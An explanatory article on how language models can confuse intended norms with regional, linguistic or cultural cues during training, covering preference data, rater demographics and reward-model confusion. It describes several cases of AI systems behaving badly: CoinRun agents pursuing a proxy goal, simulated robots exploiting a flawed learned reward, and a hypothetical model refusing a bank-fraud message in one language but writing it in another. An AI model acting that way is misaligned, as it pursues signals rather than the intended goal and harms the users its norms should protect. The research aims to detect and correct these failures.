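# Regional and cultural confounds in how language models learn norms

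## Norms, proxies and confounds

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people in most countries now ask them for advice, drafts, and sometimes help that the companies behind them want the model to refuse. The answers follow norms, which are rules about what is acceptable to do or say. A model learns most of these rules from examples, which come unevenly from the world's regions, languages and dialects. A model can therefore behave well for a reason its developers never intended, because it has associated a rule with signs of a place and has not learned the principle behind it.

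### How training puts norms into a model

Training starts with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are random. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) outlines pretraining, in which developers train the network on large collections of text to predict how each passage continues. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. It already has norms of a sort, because people scold, apologise and give advice throughout the text it learned from.

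Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning: developers collect prompts with good replies and adjust the model so that those replies become more probable. Then come comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a pile of such records makes up the preference data. From it developers train a reward model, a second network that gives every reply a single score. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set out the usual formula linking scores to judgements, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

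P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean raters are equally likely to pick either reply, and a two-point lead for reply A means they should pick it about 88 per cent of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and learn directly from the comparisons.

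Norms can enter a model at each of these points, and researchers have begun to measure how much each one matters. Bhatia and colleagues asked models 550 questions on contested topics at many moments during post-training and had another model, GPT-4o, classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning caused most of the change in the models' stances, and the change came early. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, and nearly all of that rise came in the first tenth of training. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, barely moved towards neutrality and leaned towards support instead. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5, which tended to answer such questions neutrally, so the dataset probably passed that habit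 from one company's model to another's.

Preference training changed the model's stances less in that study, because the better and worse replies in standard datasets usually express similar values. On climate change, one method still raised support by 0.27. When the researchers built pairs of replies that expressed different values, preference training reshaped the model's stances.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data. They took survey questions on which two American groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and trained models on eleven mixtures, ranging from only one group's answers to only the other's. On the questions covered in training, every training recipe exaggerated the imbalance, so a model trained on a modest majority gave the majority's answer more often than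 it appeared in the data. A second round of fine-tuning on balanced data could undo the lean, but DPO on balanced data barely changed it. The groups differed by party, religion or level of education, the models had seven or eight billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the same happens with regional groups. If it does, a small surplus of one region's opinions in the training data could become a large one in the model's answers.

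Neither study looked at pretraining. A 2026 result from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, suggests that models can also learn norms from plain text. Training a model on machine-written documents that resembled pretraining text, including stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved its conduct, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

### Intended norms and local norms

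An intended norm is a rule that developers want a model to follow. For example, they want it to refuse when a user asks for a text message that impersonates a bank to trick the reader into giving up a password, whatever language the user writes in. A local norm is a rule of conduct that properly differs between societies. If a user asks how to greet a friend's grandmother, the right answer could be a bow, a handshake or a touch of the feet, depending on the family and the country.

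Developers also intend advice about greetings to fit the society where the greeting takes place, so the model should respond to place in the second case and ignore it in the first. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes a similar distinction in its public rules. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), adapting a product to a country may alter language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of intended model behaviour, did not let localisation override any principle ranked above a "guideline", except for legal compliance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that the company has since rewritten that document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists a default of following relevant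 social norms among the additions. A model under such rules has to learn, mostly from examples, what to hold fixed and what to let vary.

A regional proxy is a sign of region, language, dialect or culture that a model uses in place of the intended norm. A model relies on one if it refuses to write the bank message because the request is in English, but would write it if asked in another language. Proxies can also cause errors in the greeting case, where the answer should depend on place. A Korean student in Lagos who asks, in Korean, how to greet a Nigerian host's grandmother needs advice for Lagos. If the reply suits Seoul instead, the model has used the language of the prompt as a proxy for the relevant country.

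### Shortcuts and the CoinRun game

Proxies of this kind are examples of shortcuts, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of their examples, which resembles the regional problem, a network learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

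The hospital in this story is a confound because it influenced both what the scans looked like and how often the diagnosis was pneumonia. A rater's region can be a confound in preference data. Suppose that the raters in one country mostly judge replies written in their own variety of English, and are also the strictest about fraud. Strictness is then correlated with spelling in the data, and a reward model can learn to give higher scores for the spelling. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, call this mistake "reward confusion" and produced it in small simulated worlds.

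A video game provides a clear demonstration of a learned proxy. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favor the rule the designers intended, and "go right" seems to have been easier to learn.

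CoinRun levels vary endlessly in their obstacles, which made the agents skilful but didn't correct their goal, because the coin's position never varied. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, far more agents went for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues moved the reward around within one corner of a maze game, the agent kept using the corner as its guide until the area was quite large. An agent can therefore learn a proxy from an imperfect correlation, which matters here because the link between a norm and a region is never perfect.

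Success rates can also hide the problem. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a program that just moved right, with random jumps and drops, collected it in 55.50 per cent because the coin often lay in its path. A model may likewise refuse a good share of fraud requests in some language for reasons that have little to do with fraud. CoinRun agents are far simpler than language models, and the game shows only that training can produce this failure. Tests are needed to find out whether it has done so in a given model.

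### The basic test, and what else could explain the result

As in the coin experiment, the test keeps the request the same, changes only the sign of region, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the intended norm requires. If the bank message is translated into another language, put into a dialect, or given an added sentence naming the user's country, the model should still refuse. If the greeting question names a different country, the advice should change, at least where the customs differ. If that question is translated but the country stays the same, only the language of the reply should change.

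Anyone can run an experiment in the strict sense on a finished model by changing the prompt and observing the output. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) describes a popular view of causation, in which a link between two things is causal if changing one also changes the other. Developers who have only a fixed set of training data cannot test for causal links this way, because they cannot change anything in the world the data came from.

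It is hard to change only the regional cue in a prompt. Stating a country adds a few words, but translating the prompt replaces every word, which also changes the model's fluency, the politeness of the request and perhaps its meaning. Suppose a model refuses to write the bank message in English but writes it in Zulu. It may be using English as a regional proxy when deciding whether to refuse, or its Zulu may be too weak for it to recognize the fraud. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the corresponding possibilities in CoinRun by counting agents that died or got stuck, which lacked the skill, separately from agents that ran skilfully to the wrong place. For the language model, one could ask in Zulu what the message is for and who it would hurt. If the model explains the trick correctly and then writes the message anyway, it has understood the request, but the norm has not carried over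 from English.

The fault may also lie in the measurement. A translator can soften a request until it no longer asks for fraud. The scorer, often another language model, can mistake a polite Zulu refusal for consent. Speakers of the language can catch both errors by reading the prompts and replies. Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92 per cent of them, but their training data were in English, and a scorer that is accurate in one language may not be accurate in another.

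Other changes are intentional. A developer may withhold some content in one country because the law there requires it, and OpenAI has promised to tell users when it does so. Deliberate policies are easier to recognise when the company publishes them, but harder to trace when a model has absorbed them from another company's chat logs, as probably happened with WildChat. Some changes are proper local adaptation, such as using different greetings in different countries. Even a refusal to write the bank message might properly end with a different fraud hotline in each country.

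More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a changed answer alone does not identify the proxy. After the coin experiment, Langosco and colleagues still could not say whether their agent sought the right-hand side or the wall that always stood there, so they built a wall it could pass through. The agent reached such a wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. A language model that treats Zulu prompts differently may be reacting to Zulu in particular, to any language that is rare in its training data, or to awkward translated phrasing. Telling these apart requires further prompts in which the three don't always occur together.

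### Why "spurious" is a judgement

Researchers usually call the correlation behind a proxy "spurious". In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other and they go together through chance or a shared cause. The link between Korean prompts and Korean manners is spurious in this sense, because a Korean upbringing leads to both. Yet when a user writes in Korean and gives no other hint, a good assistant should probably use the link. Bell and Wang's discussion of online abuse supplies the opposite case. Mentions of minority groups are stably correlated with abuse, but a filter that relies on this will penalize people for innocent mentions of those groups.

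The statistical property, then, does not determine which correlations a model ought to use. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that defined spuriousness causally. The others objected to a correlation on looser grounds, often several at once: that it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is not what a human would use (53). Each of these grounds depends on what somebody wants from the model. For example, country is relevant to choosing a greeting but not to judging a fraud, because the two tasks have different purposes. Appeals to human judgement also depend on which humans are consulted. Bell and Wang note that psychologists have drawn most of their subjects from rich Western societies and that some findings change elsewhere.

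Testing whether a rule generalises requires choosing which changes of data count, because no rule holds up under every possible change. Generalisation is therefore not neutral, though it looks like the one neutral standard of the four. A rule that associates Portuguese with the manners of Lisbon works well for users in Portugal but fails for users in São Paulo, so whether it is a shortcut depends on which users the developer means to serve.

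The findings are still empirical, since researchers can count how often a model's refusal to help with fraud disappears when the language changes. Calling the disappearance a failure also assumes that fraud is wrong everywhere, which few people would dispute. Other judgments rest on more disputed premises. For example, when an adult asks whether to marry against her parents' wishes, a model might urge deference in one language and independence in another. Someone who regards obedience to parents as a local norm may see this as proper adaptation, while someone who believes that adults everywhere may choose whom they marry will see a regional proxy. Further testing of the model would not settle their disagreement.

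## Whose text and whose judgements models are trained on

Most pretraining text comes from the web, where English is heavily overrepresented relative to its number of speakers. The best-known source is Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies and publishes a large sample of web pages. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, compare each language's share of those pages with its share of the world's speakers. English accounts for 42.1 per cent of the pages and 18.5 per cent of the speakers, Chinese for 5.6 and 14.3 per cent, and Arabic for 0.7 and 4.1 per cent. Per speaker, English has about thirteen times as many pages as Arabic.

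The exact figures depend on what one counts. Common Crawl labels each page with its main language, using an automatic detector that recognises only 160 of the several thousand spoken languages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.5 per cent in August 2026. Spanish has 6.0 per cent and German 5.9, although Spanish has several times as many speakers.

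Language is only a rough guide to region, because people write English in Lagos and Delhi as well as in Dallas. Web addresses help a little. According to Common Crawl, 29.70 per cent of pages in its 2026 crawls had European endings such as .de or .fr, against 8.89 per cent for Asia, 2.97 for South America and 0.61 for Africa. Germany's .de alone had seven times as many pages as all the African endings together. Another 44.95 per cent of pages ended in .com or .net, which sites anywhere can use. Since American sites mostly use .com, these figures don't show the American share. C4, a filtered version of the crawl, gives some indication of it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the English part of C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and news from the United States.

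### Why many speakers may have little text

A language can have millions of speakers but few web pages. In much of Africa and South Asia, schools, courts and businesses write in English or French whatever people speak at home, and much everyday writing happens in messaging apps that crawlers can't access. A few large publishers can therefore make a big difference to how much text a language has online. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) contrasts Hausa, in which the BBC and Voice of America have published news, with Fongbe, a language of Benin that has almost no digital footprint. Hausa also has far more speakers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publishing. Researchers sort languages into resource tiers by how much training text exists in them.

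Crawling loses more text because crawlers find pages by following links from addresses they already have, so they easily miss sites that few others link to. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and began asking speakers of other languages for addresses. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reported that 67 people had supplied over 4,700 addresses, a small number for an archive of this size.

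Developers then decide how much of each language to keep. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, on text that was about 90 per cent English, more than double English's share of the crawl. Few developers publish such figures, and neither OpenAI nor Google discloses the languages in its training data. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) therefore estimated the mix by having several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt, and measuring how often each language appeared. For two sizes of Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages matched the published one well, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. All the models they compared wrote English far more often than its share of the crawl would predict.

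They also found that models' scores on maths and general-knowledge tests in Japanese rose with the total computation spent on training, whatever the language of the text. Scores on Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text. Training on more English seems to improve a model's maths in Japanese without teaching it much about Japan. The relationship is loose, with Japanese training accounting for 57 per cent of the variation in culture scores, and the result covers only one country. Still, it suggests that a model can reason well in a language while knowing little about how its speakers live.

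Page counts also miss text written by machines. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about ten trillion tokens (word fragments), and Wilson and colleagues report that other models generated or curated around 40 per cent of them. Such text can pass on the habits of the models that wrote it, as WildChat probably did. Page counts also cannot show which documents shaped a particular piece of moral reasoning, so researchers have to trace that separately.

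### What the public knows about raters

Conversation logs, which developers use as a source of prompts, are similarly skewed. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chats from a website where visitors compare chatbots. Of these 600, 76.3 per cent were in English, while English speakers make up an estimated 25.9 per cent of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

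It is harder to find out who the raters are. One of the best-known public preference datasets is Anthropic's HH, short for "helpful and harmless". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) lists it as having 115 raters, no demographic balance and no comparisons in languages other than English. Even within English, preference data has narrow coverage and includes little African American Language (AAL), a variety spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. HH also does not link choices to the individuals who made them, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether raters from one place were stricter than the rest, which is the first thing to know about a regional confound.

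Some of the labelling happens far from most of the users. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya and found low pay, unpaid exposure to graphic content and, in some cases, direct employment by large technology companies. Outsiders cannot tell which models were trained on these workers' labels, or whether the workers applied their own standards or a client's written rules. If they followed a client's rules, their country might matter little.

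PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to record who the raters are. It links every judgement to one of 1,500 people and includes demographically balanced samples from the United States and Britain. But only one person judged each prompt, so a difference between a British and an American rater's scores could come from their regions or from the different conversations they read. In Community Alignment, a dataset Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, many raters judge the same prompts. The table shows how Zhang and colleagues compare the three.

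| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Choices linked to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

### Community Alignment

The 3,603 raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues hired them through a data-labelling platform for 28 to 90 dollars an hour, depending on country and education, and asked them to choose the best of four replies to each prompt. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts. Raters wrote the other opening prompts and every later prompt in conversations of two to four turns. They explained their choice for 44 per cent of the comparisons.

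Researchers normally get candidate replies by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues thought that such replies would be too alike. For the opening turn, they asked a model to write three replies together that differed in their values, and added an ordinary reply from Llama as the fourth. They call this negatively correlated sampling because having one kind of reply in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

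They did so because of a separate survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. It used two scales derived from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. For everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, the researchers prepared one reply for each end of a scale and one balanced reply. On the first scale, someone who always picked the secular reply scored 1, someone who always picked the traditional reply scored 0, and the balanced reply counted as 0.5.

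People's scores in all five countries were spread widely around the middle of two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. 21 models answered the same prompts in English, and GPT-4o placed their answers on the scales. Almost all the models' scores were towards the secular and self-expressive ends. Only 41 per cent of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both scales. The models leaned less far in that direction in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

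The 41 per cent figure calls for some caution. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on these scales, perhaps seven per scale, and a score based on seven choices varies considerably by chance. Even if people clicked at random, their scores would be widely spread around the middle. The main analysis also excluded every choice of the ordinary Llama reply, which left out the cases where people preferred what a model would have told them anyway. The finding that the models cluster together is firmer, because each model's score is an average over all the prompts and the researchers repeated the exercise 20 times.

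This bunching affects preference data because raters can choose only from the replies they are shown. If a user writes about struggling with a loss, a religious rater might prefer a reply that mentions faith, but if all four candidates are secular, the data will record only which secular reply the rater thought best. With ordinary sampling, on average across the models, just 15 per cent of sets of four contained a traditional reply and 30 per cent contained one that favoured survival values. Negatively correlated sampling raised these shares to 60 and 53 per cent. A company could hire a balanced panel of raters and still collect data in which some of their values hardly appear.

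Zhang and colleagues tested the consequences on PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o picked whichever reply better expressed a chosen value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its picks. When the candidates were PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the value better than their untrained versions about as often as chance would predict. When the candidates were varied replies from a single model, they did so roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also scored the results, so the experiment is about what such data can teach, and people might rate the trained models differently.

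Community Alignment also has gaps, as none of its five countries is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. Its survey confounds country with language, because Italians read it in Italian and Brazilians read it in Portuguese. A difference between Italian and Brazilian choices could therefore come from values or from the wording of the translations.

### Training on one group's feedback

Uneven recruitment of raters does harm only if the raters' standards pass into the model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people, nearly all from the United States or Germany, and each person rated five replies to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The replies came from a model without safety filtering,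 which the researchers sometimes instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a believer in patriarchy. Every group rated replies from the same pool, so differences in the replies could not explain differences in the ratings.

The groups did differ. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower for men than for women, and the odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44 per cent higher for Black participants than for White ones. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven models, of one to fourteen billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from the two sides of each contrast, and GPT-4o mini scored what the models wrote:

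- Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's (p = 0.002).
- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' (p = 0.010).
- Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' (p = 0.001).

The gaps are about three to five percentage points. The direction of the last two seems odd, since conservatives and Black participants had given the higher ratings for emotional awareness. Perhaps a model improves less when it is trained on ratings from people who readily call a reply emotionally aware.

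The gaps between models trained on different groups' ratings appeared only in the quality being rated. For instance, models trained on women's and on men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.860). Fine-tuning on toxicity ratings still raised emotional awareness overall, by 0.068 over an untrained model, almost as much as the 0.083 from fine-tuning on emotional awareness itself. The researchers checked only two qualities.

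How the ratings were combined mattered more than who gave them. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority's rating for each reply cut it by 0.158. This difference of 0.084 is larger than any gap between groups.

Ali and colleagues defined their training groups by gender, politics and ethnicity, not country, so their experiment does not show whether a model trained on German ratings would differ from one trained on American ratings. The ratings gave little reason to expect a difference. Once the analysis controlled for age, gender, politics and ethnicity, Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, though the difference on helpfulness came closest to significance (p = 0.073). But both countries are rich and Western, and the Germans read translations, which could have hidden a difference or created one. Raters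 in Nigeria and Sweden might disagree much more. If they did, the results for the other groups suggest that some of the disagreement would carry over to models trained on their ratings.

### Values or noise

Raters may also disagree because they are careless or have no real opinion, in which case their disagreement would not reflect regional values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report some evidence of such inconsistent rating in *Position*. One PRISM rater saw the same greeting and polite reply three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

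In PluriHarms, such errors did not cancel out over many raters. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label on 18.6 per cent of prompts. In their more detailed simulation, with five raters per prompt, the label flipped on 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted and on 11 when only the inconsistent half did.

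The inconsistent raters may not have been the noisy ones, though. The measure compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of that person's scores. A careful rater who separates mild requests from dangerous ones within each theme will also look inconsistent. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove raters with a more lenient standard along with careless ones.

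Noise is also a poor explanation for differences between groups. Age, gender, ethnicity, income and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, though country was not among the predictors. If all groups are about equally erratic, their errors should not make one group stricter than another on average. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted a simple model to each rater's labels to learn which concepts in a text, such as a mention of a weapon, led that person to call it unsafe. In a set of human safety ratings of chatbot conversations, demographic groups differed systematically in the concerns they prioritized, a pattern that random error would not produce.

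Raters can disagree consistently without holding different values. Two raters may both want helpful replies, but one may take "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the questions will not expose this misunderstanding, because each rater will answer consistently. Translating the instructions into several languages makes such misunderstandings more likely.

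Even raters without firm opinions can produce a regional pattern. The person who scored the two reactor requests so differently was probably reacting to their wording. Because wording varies with country, dialect and translation, such reactions can correlate with region across thousands of comparisons, and a reward model trained on those comparisons may learn the pattern as if it were a preference.

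## How preference learning confuses a norm with a region

A reward model learns from a rater's choices without access to the reasons behind them, so any feature that helps predict those choices can gain weight, including a dialect or a form of politeness that the rater barely noticed.

### Fitting scores to choices

The Bradley–Terry formula, written for a prompt x and two replies y and y', is

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))

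where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Developers don't know r, so they stand in a network r_θ with parameters θ and look for the parameters that minimise the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

The sum runs over all the comparisons, where y_w is the reply that won and y_l is the reply that lost. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the network gave the winner an 88 per cent chance, but 2.13 if it gave the winner only 12 per cent, so training concentrates on the choices the network gets badly wrong.

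Only differences between scores enter the formula. If raters in one country dislike both replies to a fraud request, their choice between the two will not show that dislike. The formula also has no term for the rater, so a comparison made in Lagos and one made in Lyon count as evidence about the same r. DPO fits the same formula, with a score that depends on how much more probable a reply has become since training began.

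### An illustration: respect and register

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose developers want replies to be respectful in any manner of speaking, and call respectfulness feature P. Let feature S be the use of one region's polite register, meaning the formal phrases and forms of address that people there use with strangers. In every training pair, one reply has both features and the other has neither, and raters pick the reply with both 88 per cent of the time.

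Let the score be r = w_P·P + w_S·S, where P (respect) and S (register) are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The gap between the two replies is then w_P + w_S. Since σ(2) = 0.88, any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the data best. The pair (w_P, w_S) could be (2, 0), which expresses the intended norm, (0, 2), which rewards only the register, or even (−1, 3), which penalises respect.

The outcome therefore depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent, the standard one, moves each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two replies. If both weights start at zero, they rise together and both stop at 1. This is the smallest-norm fit, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among all fits that match the data.

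A respectful reply in another region's register and a disrespectful reply in the favoured register each score 1, so the model rates them as equally good. A model that had learned only the principle would choose the respectful reply 88 per cent of the time.

The result can be worse if the network encodes the register more strongly than respect. Suppose S counts as 2 when present. Its weight then grows twice as fast, and training stops at w_P = 0.4 and w_S = 0.8. Respect contributes 0.4 to the score and the register contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The total is still 2, so the fit to the training data is unchanged, but the respectful reply wins only σ(0.4 − 1.6) = 23 per cent of the time. Something like this is plausible for real text because a register consists of particular words and endings, which are probably easier to detect than respect.

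### High test accuracy and failing robots

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held out of training. In the illustration, this check can't distinguish a model that rewards respect from one that rewards register, because the two also occur together in the held-out comparisons. Any two weights that add up to 2 give the same result.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave an early systematic demonstration with simulated robots. They generated preferences from a known "true" reward and trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and, for comparison, another to maximise the true reward.

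| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, when it should have used the distance between them. The two agree until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes it, so the robot got its highest scores by moving the spoon behind the person's head. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing robot than for the competent one, so the fault was in the reward model. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct and the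 agent learned the wrong goal from it.

Optimisation makes such errors matter more. A robot trained to maximise a score moves towards whatever the model overrates, which takes it into situations that the comparisons never covered. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles from the reaching task, performance improved almost in step with the number removed. Developers can't remove regional cues from a text as easily, because the same words convey both the content and the register.

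### Comparisons that separate the features

To settle the weights in the illustration, we can add pairs that match a respectful reply in another register with a disrespectful one in the favoured register. If raters pick the respectful reply 88 per cent of the time, then w_P − w_S = 2. Since the weights also add up to 2, respect must have a weight of 2 and the register a weight of 0. If raters split evenly instead, both weights are 1. The weights then correctly reflect that the raters care about the register, so any problem lies in what the raters value rather than in how the model learned it.

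Pairs of equally respectful replies in different registers would also work. If raters have no preference between the two replies, w_S must be zero, and about a hundred such pairs are enough to estimate it to within roughly 0.4. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call such pairs ties and tested them on a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and the number of employees were only correlated with quality in the training data. Ordinary DPO chose correctly 92 per cent of the time on similar data but only 64 per cent when the researchers reversed the correlation. Adding ties, with a winner picked at random, raised accuracy under the reversed correlation to 87 per cent and left accuracy on similar data unchanged.

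More comparisons of the original kind may not help. A million copies of the pair in the illustration would still determine only the sum of the weights. Unlimited data will bring the register's weight to zero if the features sometimes appear separately, raters choose by respect alone, and the network measures respect perfectly. But a real network measures respect only imperfectly, so a register that usually accompanies respect stays useful for predicting it, however large the dataset.

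Moya and colleagues showed mathematically that in a linear model with small score gaps, a surface feature can keep its weight in two ways, even with unlimited data. The feature may be more common in winning replies, or it may correlate with a feature that matters and pick up some of that feature's weight. In their simulations with a small neural network, accuracy when the correlation was reversed stayed at about 25 per cent as the training data grew, but rose to about 70 per cent with ties.

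According to *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a tie has no effect if the model already scores both replies equally, and ties with the largest gap in score generally correct the model most. For regional features, though, someone must first decide that the two replies are equally good. Register should not affect how a refusal to help with fraud is rated, but it may be all that matters in advice on how to greet a friend's grandmother.

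Choosing the right comparisons also helps in Chen and colleagues' small simulated worlds. In one of them, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful attempts end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success. Across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, standard preference learning sometimes rewarded the goal and sometimes rewarded calm water, as one would expect if the data don't show which of the two matters. In a version with lava to cross, a method that sought out the most informative attempts and ranked them against one another raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, though five training runs are weak statistical evidence.

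Another way to separate the features is to ask raters to explain their choices. On simulated robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that ordinary methods gained little as comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, while a method that also used stated reasons kept improving. Community Alignment already contains such reasons, but raters who are unaware that they favour a register will not mention it.

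### Region as a hidden cause

The problems so far have come from two correlated features of the replies. A rater's region adds another problem because it can influence both the questions people ask and the answers they like. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses this by treating a comparison like a medical trial, in which the prompt and its two replies are the treatment and the rater's choice is the outcome. Each person has a potential choice, L(x; y, y'), for every possible prompt and pair of replies, but the data contain only the choices that person made, so a reward model must predict the others.

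Predicting people's preferences from their recorded choices requires unconfoundedness, among other conditions, which means that the texts people judge must be statistically independent of what they would prefer. Raters who write their own prompts can easily break this condition. Suppose that raters in one country ask mainly about family duties and like deferential advice, while raters in another ask mainly about careers and like blunt advice. The reward model will learn that family questions call for deference, because nearly everyone who judged them thought so. The data contain no evidence of what the second country's raters would have said. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose requiring independence only among people who share the hidden characteristic, here region, but this works only if somebody recorded that characteristic.

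Another condition, positivity, requires every combination of prompt and replies to have some chance of appearing in the data. No collection of text can satisfy this, since almost every long reply is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with latent positivity, which requires every combination of underlying features to have some chance of appearing, provided that those features include everything that affects the score. The illustration violates latent positivity because it has no respectful replies outside the favoured register.

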